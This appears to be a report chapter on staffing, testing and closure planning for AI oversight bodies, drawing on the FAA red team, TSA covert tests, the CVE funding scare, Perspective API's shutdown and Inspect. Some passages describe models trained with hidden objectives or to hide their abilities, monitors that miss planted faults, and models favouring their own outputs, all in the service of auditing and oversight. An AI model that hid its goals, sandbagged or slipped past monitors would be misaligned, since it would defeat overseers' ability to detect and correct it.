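AI institutes can't match what AI companies pay. The regular US federal pay scale stops at about $197,000 a year. The UK's AISI adds a special allowance to civil-service pay and advertises technical jobs at up to £145,000, roughly the same as the US limit. In late 2025 OpenAI advertised $555,000 plus shares for a head of preparedness to run its work on dangerous capabilities. Less senior researchers at the leading companies often earn more than $300,000, and their shares can be worth more than their salaries.

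Public institutes still hire some excellent people. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had both worked at leading AI companies before joining. Some researchers will accept lower pay for a few years because they think the work matters, or because an institute gives them access to models from several companies. These reasons help more with hiring than with retention, so an institute should expect many researchers to leave after two or three years and have replacements ready.

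Hiring rules can matter as much as pay. US agencies can rarely employ noncitizens, which excludes a large share of the AI researchers working in the country. Since 2023, agencies have been able to skip some of the usual competitive steps when hiring AI specialists, but a freeze stopped most federal hiring from January to October 2025. The UK civil service accepts Irish, Commonwealth and some European citizens, though security vetting usually requires several years of UK residence.

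CISA uses a special DHS hiring system that can pay market rates for cybersecurity experts. A similar system would help CAISI more than the small group of specially hired experts in the House bill. Its salaries would not match AI companies' offers, but they could narrow the gap for the few specialists who would be hardest to replace.

### Safety teams that companies disbanded

A company can remove its own oversight faster than a government can. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported that the team never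 received its 20%.

In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded a second team, which had advised on how ready the company and the world were for advanced AI. Microsoft cut an AI ethics team from about 30 people to seven, then dismissed those seven in March 2023. It kept a separate office that sets its rules for responsible AI.

Disbanding a team doesn't always end its work. OpenAI moved some of the researchers to other groups and has continued to publish safety research. People who work alongside product engineers may also have more influence than a separate team that others ignore. But reorganisations make it harder for outsiders to see what safety work a company still does. A company that breaks up a safety team could publish who took over each task, how much computing power they have, and whether anyone can still delay a release. If the company can't name anyone responsible for a task, that work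 has probably stopped.

### How far AI tools can replace missing staff

AI can now do a lot of an evaluation team's routine work. It can repair test software, draft questions, mark answers and sort alerts before a person looks at them. Its effect on a depleted team depends on how much of the work it can speed up. Suppose a team of eight loses three people, and AI lets the other five do half of their work twice as fast. Each hour of work then takes 45 minutes:

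5 / 0.75 = 6.7

The five now do the work of 6.7 people, so AI has made up for a little over half the loss. If AI did its half of the work with no human effort, the five could do the work of ten. The estimate depends on how much checking the AI's work needs, and a tired team will be tempted to skip the checks.

Some of the missing work is also hard to hand over. Researchers gave Stern tips because they knew Stern. A company's engineers may privately tell an evaluator about a problem they would never type into a chatbot. When an evaluator recommends delaying a release, somebody has to defend the recommendation to people who want to go ahead.

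An oversight body that relies on AI tools may also rely on the companies it examines. Research in 2024 found that language models tend to rate their own writing more highly than people do, and that the effect was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. A body can reduce this risk by using a model from a different developer, or one it runs on its own computers, though different models can still miss the same problems.

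AI also makes it harder to notice when an oversight body has lost its skilled staff. A body that lost half its analysts would once have published fewer reports, but with AI it can publish just as many, even if nobody left could spot a mistake in them. The safest approach is to test people and AI together on cases where the right answer is already known.

### The red team whose findings went nowhere

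An oversight body can also have skilled staff and good tests and still achieve little. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The FAA, which regulates US aviation, promised better security and in 1990 created a red team of about four to eight agents who tried to get fake bombs and weapons past airport security.

At the time, airlines were responsible for screening and hired contractors to do it. The FAA's local offices also tested the screeners, but under rules meant to be fair to the airlines. Local inspectors had to put the fake bomb in an uncluttered bag, where it was easy to see on an X-ray, while red team agents hid it among other things, as a terrorist would.

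The FAA could fine an airline for failing the easy test. It considered the results of the red team's more realistic test unsuitable as grounds for a fine because the methods went beyond the official standard (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2002). AI evaluators could face the same problem if a regulation named a fixed set of tests and a red team found a dangerous failure outside it.

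In 1996 the team tested the screening of checked bags in Frankfurt. It planned 60 attempts, but screeners missed all of the first 13 fake bombs, and the FAA paused the test to give the US airlines time to improve. When the test resumed a few months later, screeners missed another 18, and the FAA ended it.

Bogdan Dzakovic, a red team member since 1995, filed a whistleblower complaint after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Dzakovic accused FAA managers of deliberately hiding bad results to protect the airlines. The inspector general investigated, and the Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers, reported the outcome to the president:

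- **Poor results.** The red team found high failure rates throughout its existence, and screening companies showed no lasting improvement.
- **No tracking.** Headquarters sent airlines letters and some fines, but did not track whether anyone fixed the problems. Local offices, which were supposed to follow up, usually didn't see the letters or the airlines' replies.
- **No feedback.** Managers rarely told the red team what had happened to its findings. After Frankfurt, FAA staff retrained screeners and Germany agreed to add more layers of security, but nobody told the team.
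- **No proof of a cover-up.** In 1999 a manager had told the team to notify local FAA security managers before some tests. Dzakovic saw this as a way to warn the airlines, but failure rates rose slightly afterwards.

The inspector general wrote of "programmatic weaknesses". The Office of Special Counsel went further, concluding that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the team, creating a substantial danger to the public. The Office thought the effect on security was the same whether managers had hidden the findings or neglected them.

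Better screening might not have stopped the attacks. FAA rules then let passengers carry knives with blades shorter than four inches, so screeners could have followed the rules and still let some of the hijackers' weapons through. But the inspector general's testers also found an alarming number of failures after September 11, which suggests that the red team was right about the general state of security.

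The new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over screening and promised to track recommendations. It also excluded all members of the old red team from covert testing. The Special Counsel objected that managers were to blame for the failures, and that the government had not identified those managers or said what it had done about them.

More recently, DHS inspectors ran secret tests at airports and raised concerns about a 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on. DHS then restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The homeland security secretary told Congress that TSA had carried out all the recommendations, but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote that the office had received no evidence of this. The required response was also overdue, since agencies have 90 days to reply and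 the report had come out on November 1.

Such a finding can be worth keeping secret because it might help an attacker, but the people who have to fix the problem need to know about it. An AI oversight body should give every serious finding a named owner, a deadline for a reply and a date for a retest. It should also tell the testers the result.

### Covert tests

In 2015, undercover DHS testers got fake weapons and explosives past TSA airport screeners in 67 out of 70 attempts, according to an ABC News report cited by Fortune (2015). One tester set off a metal detector, but the pat-down missed the fake explosive taped to the tester's back. DHS reassigned TSA's acting head. The next head, Neffenger, told senators that finding the causes of the failures was the agency's highest priority.

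A second round of tests at eight airports that year also went badly. Inspector General John Roth blamed technology, procedures and human error, and said the testers had found "layers of security simply missing", according to The Washington Times (2015). At a later U.S. House hearing, a member recalled a leaked failure rate of 75% from 2007. ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80% in 2017.

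These figures don't show a trend, because the tests differed and most of the details are secret. The testers may also know more about screening than a typical attacker, though Roth rejected the idea that the tests were unrepresentative. The inspector general's office did eight covert audits from 2004 to 2016 (Roth, 2016, *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA*), so the problem was not new.

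To test an AI monitor, outsiders would open ordinary accounts and try to misuse the model. Only one or two senior people at the company would know about the test. The testers would record whether the model refused, whether the monitor raised an alert, whether a reviewer read it, and whether anyone acted on the account. To keep the test safe, they could ask for help with an invented pathogen that has no real counterpart, or attack a computer system built for the purpose. They would need written permission first, because most companies' terms forbid this kind of use.

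### False images on the screen

Airport X-ray machines can also test screeners during normal work. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real bag. The screener presses a button to report it, and the machine then shows that it was a test. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reported that early versions inserted these pictures at fixed intervals, so screeners learned when to expect them. Some pictures were larger than the bag or appeared when there was no bag.

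Governments mostly keep screeners' scores secret, but laboratory research shows why the false images are useful. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People get used to answering "no" when they rarely find anything. The false images make targets more common and give screeners regular feedback.

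Reviewers of AI conversations have the same difficulty. If they get 1,000 false alarms and perhaps one serious case a day, a company could add 20 realistic fake cases at random times and tell the reviewer that each one was fake after they have judged it. The fakes should be as long and messy as real conversations, and staff must leave them out of the incident statistics.

This tests the reviewer but not the software that chooses what the reviewer sees. To test both, the company would have to insert the fakes before the monitor screens them. The inspector general likewise warned that false images cannot replace covert tests that use real objects.

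### Proficiency samples

US rules require medical laboratories to regularly analyse samples whose contents the sender already knows. For most tests, a laboratory receives five samples three times a year and must get at least four right. A study of results from 1994 found that hospital and independent laboratories failed about 3% of these rounds, and other sites, such as doctors' offices, about 9%.

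A pass mark of four out of five is lenient. A laboratory that gets 30% of samples wrong still has this chance of passing a single round:

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ = 53%

Laboratories also know which samples are tests. In a study published in 1985, government researchers sent disguised samples to 13 drug-testing laboratories through the clinics those laboratories served. Error rates on samples containing cocaine ranged from 0% at the best laboratory to 100% at the worst. The researchers saw signs that staff took more care with samples they knew were tests. Known test samples are therefore useful for comparing laboratories, but less useful for measuring everyday work.

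For AI, an outside organisation could send the same labelled conversations to several monitoring teams, or send evaluators a model with a flaw known only to the sender. Anthropic did the second in 2025, when it trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. In another exercise that year, AISI researchers could not reliably tell which models had been trained to hide their abilities. Both were one-off research projects, but evaluators could repeat them every year with new flaws.

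### How many faults to plant

A few planted faults tell a manager very little. A monitor that catches 90% of faults has a 35% chance of catching ten in a row, so a perfect score on ten could easily be luck. For 29 in a row, the chance is:

0.9²⁹ = 4.7%

Twenty-nine catches with no misses are therefore fairly good evidence that the monitor catches more than 90% of such faults.

The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real cases go unnoticed. If a monitor catches 60% of planted faults and 120 real cases in a year, there were probably about 120 / 0.6 = 200 real cases, so it missed about 80. This works only if the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Whoever plants the faults should not report to the person who manages the monitor.

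### A one-page score sheet

The sheet below can be filled in once a year, ideally by an outside auditor. The last column is for a fictional national institute with 40 posts that tests models and runs a monitor for misuse. The thresholds are rough judgements, and each body should agree on its own thresholds before seeing the results.

| Measure | How to count it | Good | Failing | Invented institute |
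|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of tests | Median time since the questions now in use were written | Under 12 months | Over 24 months | 19 months |
| Models examined before release | Share of major releases on an outside list | 80% or more | Under 50% | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Findings acted on | Share of serious findings over 90 days old that passed a retest | 75% or more | Under 40% | 14 of 46 (30%) |
| Vacancies | Empty posts, as a share of posts before any cuts | Under 10% | Over 25% | 11 of 40 (28%) |
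| Planted faults caught | Share that led to the right action | 90% or more | Under 60% | 22 of 40 (55%) |

Managers can make most of these numbers look better without improving anything. The easiest way to reduce vacancies is to abolish the posts. After the cuts, 89% of IES's original 192 posts were empty, but it was overstaffed relative to the 20 posts the department said it needed. A body can also raise the share of findings acted on by reporting trivial ones, so the measure counts only serious findings. Renaming a test can make old questions look new, so they keep their original dates.

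An average of the five measures would hide the worst results. The last measure and the share of findings acted on should count most, because they show whether the work has any effect. If either result is poor, the body is failing, even if it has plenty of staff and new tests.

The hypothetical institute looks busy from outside. It examined 11 major models before release and published a report on each. Its tests are aging but still work. But companies are confirmed to have fixed less than a third of the serious problems it found, and its monitor missed almost half of the 40 planted faults. With a sample that size, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 69%, so chance alone can't explain the shortfall from 90%.

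The institute is losing its ability to do its work, though it still has enough people to recover. It should examine fewer models next year, perhaps eight, and use the time saved to follow up on the 32 findings that have not passed a retest. It should fill the vacant reviewer posts before any others and plant another 40 faults in six months. If the monitor still catches fewer than 60% of them, the institute should tell the public not to rely on it.

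## Preparing for a cut, a handover or a closure

Even a healthy oversight body can lose its money at short notice. In April 2025, users of the world's main catalogue of software flaws had one day's warning that it might stop. A plan for this takes a few days to write. The best time to write it is while funding is secure, when the people who know the systems are still there and nobody will take the plan as a sign of trouble.

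It should settle six things:

- the smallest service worth keeping
- what that service costs per month
- how many months the reserve would cover
- which organisation could take over, and whether it has agreed to
- what to archive, and where
- how much notice users will get

### The smallest service and its reserve

The eight-person team budgeted earlier spends about $299,000 a month, leaving aside what it saves. In an emergency, it might decide to give each new model one modest test and keep the private questions safe:

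| Item | Calculation | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 people at $230,000 a year | $57,500 |
| Computing | One new model, with HAL's nine tests repeated three times | $13,333 |
| Security | $200,000 a year | $16,667 |
| Total | | $87,500 |

The emergency service costs 29% of normal spending. It includes no new questions, so the tests would be out of date within a year or so. It can only fill a gap until new money or a new owner arrives.

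Six months of it would cost $525,000. If the team also owes each of its eight people two months' pay on closing ($307,000) and needs $60,000 for archiving and legal advice, the reserve should be about $892,000. The earlier budget sets aside $359,000 a year, so building the reserve would take two and a half years if nothing went wrong. Some donors see a large reserve as proof that a body doesn't need their money, but publishing the calculation should help explain why it does.

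Many bodies can't save like this. US agencies usually lose any money they haven't committed by the end of the year, and many grants require the return of any surplus. These bodies can still sign a contract with an option to extend it, or arrange for another organisation to host the archive.

### How the CVE catalogue nearly stopped

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that security tools, software makers and government warnings can all refer to the same flaw. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has run the catalogue since 1999 and now does so under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). By CISA's count in 2025, 453 organisations could assign the numbers.

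On April 15, 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum wrote to CVE's board that the contract would expire the next day. Tod Beardsley, a board member, writes in *CVE Marches On* (2025) that he heard about the letter in about a dozen chat groups before he saw it in his email. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the existing records would stay online but that it would add no new ones. Researchers could still use the old records, but companies would lack the new ones they need to decide which flaws to fix each week.

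CISA kept the CVE program running that night by using an option in the existing contract, which paid for another 11 months, according to SC Media's *CISA funds CVE program in the 11th hour of contract with MITRE*. CISA could have spared users the scare by using this legal option a month earlier. People close to the program told KrebsOnSecurity that its budget had been in doubt until the last minute on earlier occasions too.

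The public contract record showed an award of about $40 million the previous year. If that covered 12 months, a three-month reserve would have cost about $10 million.

On April 16 several board members announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to take over the work. Government Technology's *Cyber Program Gets Federal Funding Extension, New Home* reported that they had been planning it for a year and that CVE would eventually move there, but it hasn't moved. The foundation's website held only a press release on the first day, and the announcement didn't mention a source of funding. MITRE still had the contract, the systems and the CVE trademark. A would-be successor needs written rights to the data, the name and the web address, which are much easier to negotiate before a crisis.

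At a meeting in May, after the rescue, the CVE Board (2025) heard that stable funding had become a top concern of the organisations that assign CVE numbers. Members agreed to send CISA a list of questions about it.

The CVE Board (2026) recorded in its January 2026 minutes that there was "no funding cliff in March" and that planning extended "well beyond that timeframe". In March, the security trade publication CSO (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Pete Allor, a board member who also co-founded the CVE Foundation, told CSO that the program used to compete for leftover money in CISA's budget and now gets its money first. With the funding settled, the foundation began to reconsider its plans.

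The new arrangement is probably an improvement, but there is little evidence for it. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told CSO that the program is "fully funded" but did not describe the terms. Allor was giving his own understanding of what had changed, and the other sources for the program's new place in the budget were anonymous. At the January meeting, a member asked again to see the contract, and the program's secretariat, which MITRE runs, said it couldn't provide a copy. CSO reported that a freedom-of-information request also went unanswered.

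Because of the secrecy, people who rely on CVE don't know when its funding will next be at risk. "Well beyond" March 2026 could mean one year or five. An oversight body should publish the date its money ends, since doing so reveals no trade secrets.

Congress has considered putting CVE into law. An amendment proposed for the yearly defence bill would let the program keep appropriated money until it had spent it, and accept voluntary contributions from abroad, according to Beardsley's account, published by the security company runZero (2026). The amendment would also put the program explicitly under CISA, whose director would appoint some of the board. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA sees value in a statute but has warned against rigid rules. Money that doesn't expire would remove the rush at the end of each year, but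 Congress would still have to provide it.

Steady funding may also not be enough, because AI is finding flaws so quickly. CVE had published more than 67,000 records by mid-September 2026 and expected 96,000 by the end of the year (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*). In September, CISA published a plan to improve the records' quality. Experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released its baseline figures (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the records are improving.

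### One catalogue or several

Alternatives appeared almost at once. The Stack reported that Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched a decentralised numbering system within days of the CVE Foundation's launch. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025. A 2022 EU law had already required this database, although CSO presents it as a response to the crisis. Some Europeans now want EU product-security law to refer to ENISA's identifiers instead of CVE's.

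As long as CVE depends on one contract with one government, a budget dispute in Washington can stop a service used worldwide. *Strengthening the CVE Program*, from the industry group Cybersecurity Tech Accord, makes a similar point but proposes more international support as the remedy.

The case against is that a catalogue of this kind is useful because there is only one. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told SC Media that split standards work against the whole purpose of CVE. CISA argues that fragmentation would erode trust. CISA has an interest in keeping the program, but the cost of confusion is easy to estimate. Suppose two catalogues each list the same 96,000 flaws in a year, and software correctly matches 98% of the entries. That leaves:

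96,000 × 0.02 = 1,920

flaws with a missing or wrong match. A company could fix a flaw under one number and overlook a warning about it under the other. The work also grows quickly with more catalogues, since two need one set of links but five need ten.

Treating the records and the numbering separately resolves much of this disagreement. Extra copies of the records add safety without causing confusion, but extra numbering systems do confuse people, so it's better to have one system that several organisations can keep running. VulnCheck, a security company, reserved blocks of CVE numbers to hand out if the program faltered. A second catalogue that gets most of its entries from the first is a weaker backup than it looks, because most of its new entries would stop if the first catalogue did.

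AI incident databases are still small enough for their operators to agree on shared incident numbers and keep full copies of one another's records. If they waited until one database had closed, they would have to match thousands of incidents by hand.

### The end of the Perspective API

Google's Jigsaw unit launched the Perspective API in 2017. This free online service scores text from 0 to 1 for how "toxic" it is, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. News sites used it to moderate comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw will close it on December 31, 2026, saying it is moving on to "new challenges".

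In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 140 used it as their measuring instrument: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter text for training language models, and 61 to evaluate language models. Stanford's evaluation suite, HELM, also relied on it.

Much of the damage came before the closure. Jigsaw retrained its toxicity-scoring model without numbering the versions, so the same text could get a different score a year later. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of test sentences, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, reducing the number labelled toxic by 49%. The same rescoring changed the ranking of 37 models in HELM's toxicity test, although those models had not changed.

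Researchers could also see biases they could not explain. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97, but Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the training data or how. Because developers used Perspective both to filter training text and to grade the finished models, a model that had learned Perspective's mistakes would score well for repeating them.

After December 31, nobody will be able to repeat any of these measurements. To limit the loss, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. They left out the texts for legal and ethical reasons, so users have to get those from the original datasets, and some posts may be gone. The service handled that many requests in about 17 minutes at its peak, but the archive covers research much better than this comparison suggests because it includes the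 major benchmarks. Researchers can't use it to score new text.

The paper sets out ten requirements for a replacement and argues that seven of them apply to any measurement infrastructure. Two of the seven matter most for keeping an evaluation suite going:

- Every result should name the exact version of the model, data and measure behind it, as EleutherAI's harness already does for its tests.
- Several institutions should share the funding, so that the loss of any one of them slows the work but doesn't end it.

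The most popular open alternative, Detoxify, covers seven languages to Perspective's 18 and was trained on Jigsaw's own data. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but the default model name always points to the latest model, so researchers who switch to it could have the same problem again.

Hartmann and colleagues admit they have not built or tested a replacement or worked out what one would cost. They write that "no durable model exists" for the shared funding they want. Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published more than its competitors, so Perspective was not necessarily worse than their tools. The requirements mostly reflect researchers' needs, and moderators or targets of abuse might have different ones.

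The cost of the emergency service gives a rough idea of how widely to split the funding. If four funders each pay a quarter of the eight-person team's budget, two can leave and the remaining half will easily cover that service. If three leave, the remaining quarter falls just short. Splitting the funding only works if the funders don't all depend on the same source of wealth.

A closure can go much better than this. Meta built Dynabench, a platform where people write questions to fool AI models, and in 2022 transferred it to MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to do something similar, or at least to release the old model versions and labelling instructions. These would be easy for Jigsaw to release now, while its staff still know where everything is.

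### What would survive of Inspect

AISI has done part of this in advance by releasing Inspect, its evaluation software, under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and use it. Outside users could therefore keep running their tests if ministers closed AISI, but Inspect is only one part of what AISI has.

| Part of AISI's work | If AISI closed |
|---|---|
| Inspect's code and its history | Survives in every copy |
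| Public tests that run on Inspect | Survive, but go out of date without upkeep |
| The account that publishes official updates | Lost or unguarded unless AISI hands it over |
| Private tests | Survive only if the government keeps them or passes them on |
| Early access to companies' models | Ends, unless the companies agree to new terms |
| Secret government information | Stays with government |
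| Legal powers | None to pass on, since AISI tests models by agreement |

A private group could copy Inspect, but it would have to earn companies' trust itself. It also couldn't take on legal powers, which would matter more for the EU AI Office. If that office closed, another public body would have to take over its duties.

Control of official updates is easy to forget. Most users install Inspect from a public package repository, and whoever controls its account there can send new code to all of them. An abandoned account would be a good target for an attacker like the one behind the xz backdoor. AISI should choose a second owner for the account now, ideally an organisation that already helps with the software.

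Someone would also have to pay for the upkeep. The institutes and companies that use Inspect could easily afford the $460,000 a year for two maintainers, but they would have to agree on how to split it.

### Secret tests and sensitive findings

Material the body never meant to publish is the hardest to deal with. In 2014, staff clearing a storage room near Washington found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, in a laboratory that had passed from one government agency to another in 1972. Officially, only two laboratories in the world held the virus, one in the US and one in Russia. An evaluator that closes could similarly leave behind an old laptop or an unchecked cloud account containing a method for getting weapons advice out of a model.

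| Material | Who could hold it | When to destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions on ordinary skills | An evaluator with no financial tie to developers | Rarely; publish them once they are out of use |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | A government institute or laboratory with the right security | When no qualified holder wants them |
| A company's confidential information | The company, or a successor it approves | When the agreement requires it |
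| An unfixed weakness in a model | The developer and a government security agency | The body's own copies, once both confirm receipt |

Publishing retired questions is better than deleting them because outsiders can then check the old scores. Dangerous material is different, since it can stay dangerous long after it stops being useful as a test. Suppose a new holder has a 2% chance each year of leaking it. Over ten years, the chance of a leak is:

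1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

Over two years it is only 4%. If a test will be useful for about two years, the transfer agreement should require the new holder to destroy it after that time. If the only organisations willing to take the test have weak security, or want it mainly because it might be valuable one day, the closing body should destroy it.

Destroying files is also an easy way to hide embarrassing results, so two people should approve each deletion, one of them from outside the body, and the body should publish a list of what it destroyed and why. It can nearly always keep a summary of the conclusion, such as which model failed and how badly. For each file it hands over, it can publish a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that later readers can check that a test is the original.

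The law limits these choices. US agencies need permission from the National Archives to destroy official records, and UK departments have duties under public-records law. Nobody should delete anything that a court or an investigator might need. A non-profit has more freedom, but its contracts with AI companies may already specify what happens to the companies' information.

### Nine months to go

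Suppose the eight-person team learns that its only grant will end in nine months. It has no savings, and the remaining $2,964,000 of the grant will cover its usual budget for those nine months. It can carry on as normal and hope for a renewal, or it can stop buying new questions in month 4 and cut back to the emergency service in month 7.

| | Carry on as normal | Shrink in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1–3 | $898,000 | $898,000 |
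| Months 4–6 | $898,000 | $754,000 |
| Months 7–9 | $898,000 | $263,000 |
| Two months' pay for eight people | $307,000 | $307,000 |
| Archiving and legal advice | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Left at the end | −$97,000 | $683,000 |

If the team carries on as normal, it can't pay its closing costs. If it shrinks in steps, it has enough left for almost eight more months of the emergency service, provided the donor lets it spend the money after the grant ends. It should ask for permission in the first week. US federal research grants often allow one extension of up to a year, but not just to use up leftover money, so the team would need to show it still has work to finish.

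| Month | What to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Tell the staff. Ask the donor for an extension. List every dataset, account, contract and key. Ask the ten most important users what they would lose. |
| 2 | Approach possible successors and new donors. Ask AI companies whether their agreements can move to another body. |
| 3 | Announce the closing date publicly, with the conditions under which the work would continue. |
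| 4 | Decide. Without signed funding for at least another year, stop commissioning questions and start the handover. |
| 5 | Have the successor run the tests on its own computers, using only the written instructions. Fix whatever goes wrong. |
| 6 | Publish the last full set of results. Five people leave. |
| 7 | Start the emergency service. Transfer the software accounts and the web address. |
| 8 | Transfer or destroy the sensitive material. Deposit the public archive with two separate hosts. |
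| 9 | Check that a stranger can open the archive and reproduce an old score. File the final accounts. |

The announcement in month 3 is the hardest step. It gives users six months to find a replacement, and some of them may speak up for the team or offer money. But it could also scare off donors and lead the best staff to look for other jobs. Telling staff later wouldn't help much, since they would probably hear rumours and leave without handing anything over. The team can make the two months' pay conditional on staff staying until an agreed date, which gives them a reason to finish the handover.

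The decision in month 4 should depend on signed agreements. A donor's encouragement is not enough, and even pledged money can be slow to arrive, as the Open Source Security Foundation found. The manager should write down the date and the condition in month 1, because by month 4 there will almost always be a promising conversation that seems to justify waiting.

A team that is closing for good also needs to name a person or a host organisation to send in final reports, keep financial records and answer questions about the archive after the last day. Recipients of US federal grants, for example, have 120 days to send in their final reports and must normally keep their financial records for three years.

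If new money arrives in month 8, the team will have lost five experienced people under the plan, and replacing them could take six months or more. The three who stayed can keep testing new models in the meantime. They should call their former colleagues first, because some may not have found another job yet.
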